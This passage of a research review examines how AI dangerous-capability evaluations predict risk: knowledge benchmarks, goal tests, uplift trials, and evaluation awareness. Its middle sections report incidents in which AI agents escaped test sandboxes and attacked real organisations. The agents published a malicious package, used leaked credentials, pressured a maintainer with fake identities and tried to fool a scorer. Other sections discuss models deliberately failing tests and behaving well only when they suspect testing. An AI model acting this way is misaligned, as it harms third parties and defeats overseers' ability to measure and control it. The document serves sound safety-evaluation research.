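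Release dates don't fully explain this pattern, because some models are generally better than others released at about the same time. When Krakauer removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models, one factor still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%.

### When the link weakens

If the link between knowledge and task success comes largely from developers improving everything at once, it could weaken when they train for one kind of work. Two analyses show signs of this. In Krakauer's data, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from after September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. After adjusting for release date, Zhu found that GPQA fell into a different group from the tests of professional and agentic work. This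 result is only suggestive, because the split didn't meet the standard Zhu had set in advance for counting a second factor.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a borderline second pattern, in which models are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. Individual models can differ greatly from the general trend. According to *APTBench* (2025), Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score of the models compared but did worse on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, than many models with lower MMLU scores. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models and found almost no relationship between skill at answering questions about long documents and success at coding or using tools.

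Saturation weakens the correlation between knowledge scores and task success, even if the underlying abilities are still correlated. In APTBench's comparison, most models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60. When knowledge scores are that close, a few ambiguous questions can change the models' ranking, and the small differences in scores can't explain the large differences in task success.

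Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face an even harder problem, because they usually want to know about a model stronger than any before it. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) examined methods that estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a tenth of its questions. When the researchers fitted these methods to weaker models and applied them to the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than averaging the results on a random sample of questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a way to fill gaps in tables of scores, but excludes the case where only weaker models are available for comparison. PACE's own test is easier, because it predicts most of the held-out models using both stronger and weaker ones. PACE's researchers warn that errors may grow for models trained in new ways, and that a developer who knew the 100 questions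 could train for them.

### The same ranking with very different risks

Even if knowledge scores ranked models perfectly by task success, they would not show how often each model succeeds, which is what a capability threshold depends on. Suppose five models take a knowledge test, and an evaluator wants to know how often each could complete a long intrusion into a computer network. The numbers below are invented, and the last two columns show two possible sets of success rates.

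| Model | Knowledge score | Task success, version 1 | Task success, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| C | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| D | 70% | 4% | 4% |
| E | 80% | 5% | 60% |

In both versions, the rank correlation between knowledge and success is exactly 1. But model E nearly always fails in one version and usually succeeds in the other, and you can't tell from the knowledge scores which version is true. Testing A to D on the task wouldn't tell you either. A straight line through their results predicts 5% for E, which could be exactly right or 55 points too low.

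A small improvement in reliability at each step can produce a jump like this. If an intrusion has 32 steps and any failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 91% of the time completes the whole attack about 5% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so their success rates would differ from these, but small gains per step can still greatly raise success on a long task.

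An evaluator needs results from the task itself to convert a model's rank into a level of performance. Epoch AI does this for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The number means little alone, so Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each index value. Some of the curves are steep, so a small rise in general ability brings a large rise in the score on those benchmarks.

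PACE can predict levels for the same reason, since its researchers fitted it to real agentic scores. In computer security, where many models have taken the same tests, a developer could use a similar method to screen versions of a model during training and decide when to run the full test. If the threshold were 50%, a predicted 20% would probably justify waiting, but a predicted 47% would be too close to rely on. In biology, nobody has the data to fit such a curve to laboratory success. Active Site gave its participants models from three developers at once, so its trial produced a single success rate for all the models combined.

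## What does a model's knowledge of its own situation add?

The knowledge tests described so far cover the outside world, such as cells, proteins or software. A model can also know about itself and its circumstances, including that it is a language model, whether someone is testing it, and whether the people and computers it deals with are real. Researchers call this situational awareness. It matters most for misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only in the test. But situational awareness isn't proof of bad intentions, since an ordinary assistant needs some of it to tell users what it can't do.

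### From a quiz to recognising a test

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024, contains more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask a model to recognise its own writing or predict its own behaviour. Others ask whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user, or give an instruction that a model can follow only if it knows what it is. All 16 models tested beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. A model's general knowledge score only partly predicted its score on the dataset.

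Evaluation awareness has since become the main concern. In 2025, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If you picked one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

A quiz may understate what an agent can find out by exploring its environment. In April 2026, AISI described an open-source agent it had placed in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

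### Awareness can bias a score in either direction

Suppose a model can complete a task 60% of the time, but recognises half of its tests and deliberately fails those. Its measured success rate is 30%, the same as that of a weaker model that always tries. A model could deliberately fail knowledge tests in the same way.

In behavioural tests, the direction of the bias depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), found that models generally don't attack outsiders when they suspect an alignment test, but that models that do attack often say their surroundings are simulated. So a model that suspects an alignment test may look safer than it is, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. In the summer of 2026,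 however, several models attacked real targets while insisting that the targets were simulated.

### Anthropic's models on the real internet

After searching 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In each incident, the model's task was to find a secret string on a fictional company's computer. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

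Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks these systems all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

Anthropic first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI run, without any context, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its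 actions.

Part of this gap arose because the copies hadn't seen the false statement that there was no internet access. But other results suggest bias. When Anthropic paused the run and asked about real-world harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, or 27% if told that the operators wouldn't read the answer. Analysis of the model's internal activity also found possible signs of unspoken doubts, though Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive.

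Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real, or at least hedged, from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model took the next step outside its sandbox about 45% of the time either way. One line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica did stop the original plan, but in 22% of replays the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

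Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it said 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model always conceded that nobody had. The table shows how often it acted against the company when Anthropic replayed the run with different cues.

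| Cue added to the record | Replays with any action against the company | Replays with more than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner saying that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

For Opus 4.7, permission made a large difference, but whether the target was real made almost none. Quizzing the model only on whether the company was real would therefore have missed the problem.

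Instructions can also lose their effect within a few turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 just before a harmful step which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The actual runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

### AISI's replay

In UK AISI's own incident, also in July, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no faulty connection was involved. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

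Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more. Long runs produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the model works from a summary of its work so far. They edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

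After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate didn't fall, and even with all 16 edits it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

The position of the information may explain why AISI's 16 edits failed when a single line worked in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, right before the decision, while AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. This explanation would fit the way Anthropic's reminders lost their effect.

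Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that the attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers think this may partly be because it suspected an alignment test. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised simulations too readily for them to trust the results.

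Earlier laboratory experiments found models that state a risk correctly and then take it. The replay extends that finding to a much more capable model and an attack that had really happened. The replay was still a simulation, so models were right when they wrote that the maintainer wasn't real. But Mythos 5 had written the same about the actual maintainer, often for bad reasons. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects.

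### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In the third case, the agents knew they were in a test and wanted to know how it worked. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym hacking benchmark. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about this at the time.

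METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, because the flaw they were meant to exploit wasn't exploitable. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got each string, so they looked for a way to fool it. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

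As far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. The agents correctly believed they were being tested but were mistaken about how, and that mistake led to the attack. Situational awareness that is partly wrong can be at least as dangerous as accurate awareness.

### What each kind of test would have missed

A knowledge test would have revealed few problems with Mythos 5. It could usually recognise a real system from a single result, and with enough information it said that the attack would harm someone. A tester would have had to let it act to discover that these answers didn't guide its behaviour.

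A goal-achievement test scored only on the secret string would have missed the problem for a different reason. Mythos 5 ran out of time in its PyPI run while preparing another malicious package, and Opus 4.7 stopped when the company's system no longer responded. Both runs would apparently have counted as failures, although the models had broken into real companies. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the scorer would have credited the agents with solving impossible tasks if they had submitted the strings.

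Anthropic's alignment tests, which look at propensities, missed the problem too. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model more misaligned.

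Anthropic's tests had also never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Evaluators can add that case now, but they can't list every situation in which a model might misbehave.

### Why powerful goal tests are hazardous

A goal-achievement test in computer security gives a capable model tools, a target and many hours to keep trying, usually with its safeguards turned off. Evaluators need these conditions to measure the model's full ability, but the same conditions make an accident more likely and more serious than in a quiz, which gives the model nothing to act on.

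How often accidents happen depends heavily on the setup. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) at AISI. A low rate in one set of tests is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in a harder test with more open internet access.

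Broken tasks seem particularly dangerous. On an ordinary benchmark, an unsolvable question only distorts the score, but a persistent agent may look for a solution elsewhere. Examples include OpenAI's impossible tasks and some of AISI's prompts, which wrongly led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Broken tasks can't fully explain the misbehavior, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

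In another of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but the command to end the task didn't work. During the run, the model tried to quit seven more times and broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic later replayed the incident in which its internal research model had started attacking outsiders after its target shut down. This time the instructions offered a way to stop without penalty, a precaution that takes little effort, and the model used it within four turns in every replay.

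### How testing has changed

AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff must now justify it each time. The institute is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI says that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". OpenAI similarly concluded from the Hugging Face attack that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an intrusion must not depend on one another.

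Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test or training run if the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also sets requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its alignment tests now include simulated versions of the incidents, and it is adding longer runs, impossible tasks and groups of agents.

In one of the new tests, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In another test, models can't finish the task without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. None of Anthropic's released models attacked a simulated Hugging Face. The newer models look safer, but an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehavior,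 so the percentages don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in real use.

The drawback of stricter isolation is that a sealed environment is usually easier to recognise as a simulation. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway. That seems sensible, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its targets were real. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when a model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be causing the good behaviour.

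## Which results say more about risk, and for which threat?

A test result is evidence about risk only if dangerous and harmless models would tend to get different results. If a harm requires certain knowledge, a model without it probably can't help much, so a low score on a knowledge test is reassuring. A high score shows little, because plenty of harmless models know the same things. When a model is tested on achieving a realistic goal, success shows that it has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts, supplied too few tools or stopped too early.

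### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it could give decisive help with some specific catastrophe. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. If 95% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones pass a knowledge test, then 95 dangerous and 540 harmless models pass. A model that passes therefore has a 15% chance of being dangerous (95 out of 635), while a model that fails has a 1.4% chance (5 out of 365).

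The table repeats the calculation for a goal-achievement test and for a saturated knowledge test.

| Invented test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Realistic goal | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Saturated knowledge | 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |

Passing the goal test is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous, while failing the unsaturated knowledge test is stronger evidence that it is not. Failing the saturated test would also be informative, but only 46 of the 1,000 models do, so the evaluator's estimate of the probability of danger nearly always stays at about 10%.

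In this example, failing the goal test is weak evidence that a model is harmless only because 40% of dangerous models fail it. If better elicitation let 90% of dangerous models pass, and harmless models did no better, a failure would lower the chance of danger to 1.2%. Failing a goal test can therefore be as reassuring as failing a quiz if testers put enough effort into elicitation.

A low score often doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). On a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Researchers on a Google project then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed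 several attempts.

No test can prove that an ability is absent, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators who study misuse only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could. They have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training and the chance to retrain it. Those advantages may be enough against amateurs, but not against a state with its own specialists, or against anyone once the model's weights are public.

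### When the harm has another route

A low score is reassuring only if the harm requires what the test measures. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, call this assumption proxy validity and want regulators to make developers state and defend it. The assumption is false if there is an unexpected way to cause the same harm without what the test measures.

The flask of cells is a harmless example. A model that can't explain why the liquid is yellow and cloudy fails the troubleshooting question, but it could still tell its user to throw the flask away and start again from a frozen sample. The user might then have living cells on day 28 without a diagnosis, so the model's failure on the question doesn't show that the user would fail.

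In the invented example, suppose such a route exists and 30% of dangerous models fail the knowledge test instead of 5%. A failure then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 7.7%, rather than to 1.4%.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build this into a model of biological attacks. When an attacker has to complete several stages in turn, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. When a stage has several alternative routes, the chance of getting through it is:

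P(stage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. If three routes each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 49%. An evaluator who tested only one route would estimate the chance at 20%.

Stages that must succeed one after another are more reassuring. Suppose an attack has one stage that depends on information and two physical stages that each have a 5% chance of success. If a model raises the first stage's chance of success from 20% to 90%, the overall chance rises from 0.05% to 0.23%, which is more than four times as high but still very low. But Anterola and colleagues warn that this protection is temporary, because automated laboratories and biological design software are weakening the physical barriers.

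Goal tests depend on the same assumption. If Jia and colleagues are right that basic laboratory skills are enough for the simplest path to misuse, people who would succeed on that path could fail a trial that demands harder skills.

### Four threats

The more informative kind of test depends on what the person or system behind the threat already has. CSIS compares this to a ladder that different people have partly built. A model adds some rungs, and the risk depends on how many are still missing.

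| Threat | More informative evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with a known weapon | Laboratory trials with beginners | They go out of date within months |
| Experts designing a new weapon | Hard prediction tests to rule danger out, trials with experts to rule it in | Software tools may replace the model's own predictions, and nobody has standardised the trials |
| An autonomous cyberattack | Attacks on realistic targets | The targets lack active defenders, and a failure may reflect weak elicitation |
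| A misaligned model | Success at covert tasks, together with evidence about propensities and safeguards | The model may fail on purpose |

**A novice with a known weapon.** Knowledge tests used to work well for this threat. As long as models did worse than specialists on biology questions, developers could argue that a novice wouldn't get expert help from them. Current models beat the specialists, so the tests no longer support that argument, and a laboratory trial is more informative. Active Site's trial ruled out the high success rates that many forecasters had expected.

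But the 2025 result is weak evidence about models from 2026, which no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. In the trial's cloning task, 12 of the 77 people with models succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had ended up using pieces of DNA and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded. If all 60 people who had requested materials had chosen DNA and a method that could work, and the same share had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes. This is probably an overestimate, because the 29 may have been more able than the rest.

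A written question about that one choice would probably have shown the improvement as soon as the new models came out. Knowledge tests can therefore still be useful for this threat if they target a step where people got stuck in a trial.

A team of experts designing a new weapon already has the laboratory skills, so a model would mainly contribute predictions, ideas and judgment. Knowledge tests therefore reflect this threat more closely than the threat from novices. The hardest ones use unpublished experimental results and aren't saturated, so poor results on them are still informative. GPT-6 Astra's poor results on OpenAI's four prediction tests are evidence that it couldn't replace a leading specialist.

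However, a model that can't predict what a genetic sequence does may be able to run a specialised program that can. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. This took experts, specially trained models and a lot of laboratory work, but an expert team in this threat model would already have the expertise and be able to do the laboratory work. Failure on a prediction test is more reassuring if the model could use such software during the test.

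Evaluators would need trials with experts to show that a model is dangerous. Anterola and colleagues rate Anthropic's uplift trials as the most relevant biology evidence available, though outsiders can't replicate them. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without a model. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.0, and Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic published no margins of error, so the pattern may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and given less help than it could.

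States need to be considered separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects them to gain less in relative terms because they already have a high level of capability, but notes that a modest improvement by a state could matter more. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. A single average could hide a large effect on the few people who matter most.

Goal tests are clearly better for assessing the risk of an autonomous cyberattack, because a model that attacks a realistic network is doing most of what a real attack would involve. A quiz adds little once testers can watch the model attack.

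A successful attack in a test still isn't a measure of harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for each kind of attack as:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. A test on a simulated network measures only the chance of success. That may be enough to show whether a model has reached OpenAI's thresholds, which describe what the model can do, but not whether it has reached Google DeepMind's, which depend on additional expected harm. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold and not the other's.

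A low success rate can also still be dangerous, because attackers can try many times. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network cost a median of $168. At that price, a model that succeeded only once in 20 attempts would cost about $3,400 per successful attack. Many criminals could afford that, though they would risk discovery with each attempt.

Both kinds of test are weakest when the threat is a misaligned model, because the model may fail on purpose. Suppose that half of the dangerous models in the invented example deliberately fail every test. Then only 47.5% of the dangerous models pass the knowledge test, compared with 60% of the harmless ones, so a fail raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 12.7%. An evaluator who didn't suspect deliberate failure would take the same result as evidence that the model is safe.

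Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned system might find ways to cause harm that no human has thought of, and these might not require any of the skills tested. Evaluators who study misuse have the hard but more limited task of anticipating what a human attacker would think of.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends heavily on the unproven claim that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The company argued that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of severe harm that needed no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion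 or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

The second case falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents. But they show that one bad change by somebody with the right access can do a lot of damage. Much larger harms might take many steps over a long time, so stealth could still be necessary for those.

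The reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported Google DeepMind's narrow claim that Gemini didn't reliably succeed at the stealth tasks the company had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth it would need in actual use. They reached similar conclusions about situational awareness.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a further problem, which is that the awareness tests may measure how well a model acts as an agent rather than how aware it is. Its safety case relies mainly on controls that limit what the model can do, and it says there is a strong case for dropping the argument from inability. Dropping it seems right for current models, since many of them can clearly detect when they are being tested. Success at a covert task is still worth looking for, because a model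 is unlikely to succeed by accident.

### The case for cheap benchmarks

Given these weaknesses, the main argument for knowledge tests is that they are cheap enough to run on every version of a model, so they might give early warning that a more expensive test is needed.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, work out how early such a warning would come. They place all dangers on one scale and estimate a model's level by the most dangerous ability that any test has demonstrated. If the tests cover the scale evenly, the chance that they have detected a crossed threshold is:

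P(detected) = 1 − e^(−k·d)

Here d is how far the AI model is past the threshold, and k is how sensitive the tests are in that part of the scale. When the AI model crosses the threshold, d and the chance of detection are both 0. With k equal to 1, the chance is 63% at one unit past the threshold and 90% at 2.3 units. Doubling the sensitivity halves those distances. Some delay is unavoidable in this mathematical model, so a developer that wants a warning in time has to set its alarm below the level it's worried about.

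The formula also shows that adding easy questions doesn't help, because they increase sensitivity only at levels the models passed long ago. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current level of the best models and tests for much more severe dangers. Their model assumes that tests never give false alarms, which fits goal tests better than quizzes.

Another argument for simple tests is that realistic ones are hard to get right. The forum post *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* starts from the control-theory result that a good controller has to contain a model of the system it controls. It suggests that a test of a complex task may likewise need to be almost as complex as the task. One reply is that scientists often face this problem and solve it by taking simple measurements and validating them extensively. This is good advice,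 but simple tests for dangerous capabilities still lack that validation.

### Uplift as the standard measure

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the field should make what people can do with a model a core safety metric. Their reason is that benchmarks, outside judges and red teaming all examine the model's output, and rarely measure what somebody could do with the model that they couldn't do before.

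They propose at least three conditions for each study: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The main result is a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that needs the closest scrutiny. Testing the model alone shows whether people are getting all they could from it, and the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues often weren't. A study that skips this test can understate what a more skilful user could achieve.

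Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in studies of dangerous capabilities, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, whereas most research is designed to avoid false alarms. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would be worrying, for example a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. When a study finds no significant difference, researchers should test whether the data exclude an effect of that size.

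By that standard, Active Site's trial is more informative than its result of "no significant difference" suggests. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 2.62, which excludes a fivefold increase in success on the core tasks but not the twofold increase that Anthropic has used as its threshold. Whether the trial is reassuring depends on which of these increases would be dangerous, and that isn't a question of biology alone.

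The ratio doesn't show how large the success rates are. An increase from 0.01% to 0.05% and one from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5, although the second produces 1,000 times as many additional successes. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report the two success rates.

Small uplift studies can mislead as badly as benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the Beam model with Kimi K3 as aids to novices writing a plan, with no laboratory work. The differences weren't statistically significant and one participant was an extreme outlier, yet the report concludes that neither model offers material uplift. A small study that finds no significant difference can't support that conclusion, though the developer treated the trial as only one piece of evidence.

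Older studies are often no better. Of the nine that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four give no sample size.

### Regular trials to check the benchmarks

A good trial takes months, but developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial. In the METR article, Luca Righetti therefore proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each release while a separate programme runs in-depth trials about twice a year. Each trial would show whether people are still interpreting the benchmark results correctly.

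Cost isn't the main obstacle. The table uses METR's figures.

| Study | Cost | Use with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | $1.9 million | New participants and another eight weeks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million (estimate) | Quick to repeat |
| LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions | $2.9 million | Quick to repeat |

Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million. Developers pay for a benchmark only once, which makes it look far cheaper, but Righetti notes that models now beat most benchmarks within months. After that, a benchmark can no longer show that models fall short of experts, which is what made it valuable. Skilled staff are harder to find than money. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, although Righetti thinks later trials could go faster.

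Righetti says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward because most costs are fixed. That's true if everyone in one group can use all the models. But to find out which model helped, the researchers would need a separate group for each, and with success rates around 5%, each group would have to be large.

The proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards. Nobody can do that with a model whose weights are public, so its trial has to happen before release. Righetti also wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to build.

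Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and use past trials to forecast uplift from benchmark scores, running new trials only as spot checks or when a model's forecast crosses a set limit. The goal is sensible, but two trials a year would provide only four data points after two years, each from a different generation of models. Until there are many more data points, trials can show that a benchmark is no longer informative, but evaluators can't use them to reliably convert a score into a success rate.

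### Layered suites

One compromise is to run cheap tests first and expensive ones only on the models that pass. In the invented example, 365 of the 1,000 models, five of them dangerous, fail the knowledge test and skip the goal test. Assuming that the two tests make their mistakes independently, a model that passes both has a 68% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes only the knowledge test has a 6.9% chance. If the saturated knowledge test is used first, only 46 models skip the goal test, so screening saves almost nothing. Most developers are now close to that situation in biology.

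*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agentic biology tests, suggests a better way to choose the layers. Its tasks should correspond to the steps of a path to harm, which makes gaps in coverage easier to see. Together, the tasks help estimate whether a model could complete the whole path, although a model that can do each step separately may still fail to combine them. Where possible, a program should check the results instead of a human or another model.

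Evaluators then have to combine the results, but a single number would hide important differences between them. *FUSE* (2026) keeps a model's knowledge, its resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of its answers separate, because they are in different units and describe different stages of misuse. A model that refuses to share what it knows is less of a risk than its knowledge alone would suggest, while a model that resists most misuse can still be a serious risk if the few answers that get through are very useful.

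### Checking a test without a catastrophe

Ideally, evaluators would check their tests against real disasters, to see whether models that tested as more dangerous went on to cause more harm. They can do some of this in computer security, where there are breach reports and estimates of losses, but the data are poor. For example, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

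Forecasts of biological attacks can't be checked against real outcomes, because successful sophisticated attacks are so rare. Anterola and colleagues say their model of biological risk "cannot be back-tested". Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, but they have no record of attacks to use to correct those estimates.

One substitute is to check harmless tasks against each other. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift on pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for results on one to predict results on the other. They suggest two different minimums. In their main text, the first task must explain more than 25% of the variation in the second, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which explains only about 6%. The lower figure seems far too weak for a decision about catastrophic risk. Even a strong link between harmless tasks might not extend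 to a dangerous one that nobody can test.

The outbreak forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected are another substitute. The median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 1.3% if half of the novices with models succeeded at the core tasks, and 0.3% if 5% did. These forecasts connect a test result to a level of harm, which no benchmark does. But before they saw the trial's results, the middle half of the forecasters gave answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. A year without an outbreak would do little to show which answer is right, because the chance of such a year is 99% if the risk is 1% and nearly 100% if the risk is 0.005%.
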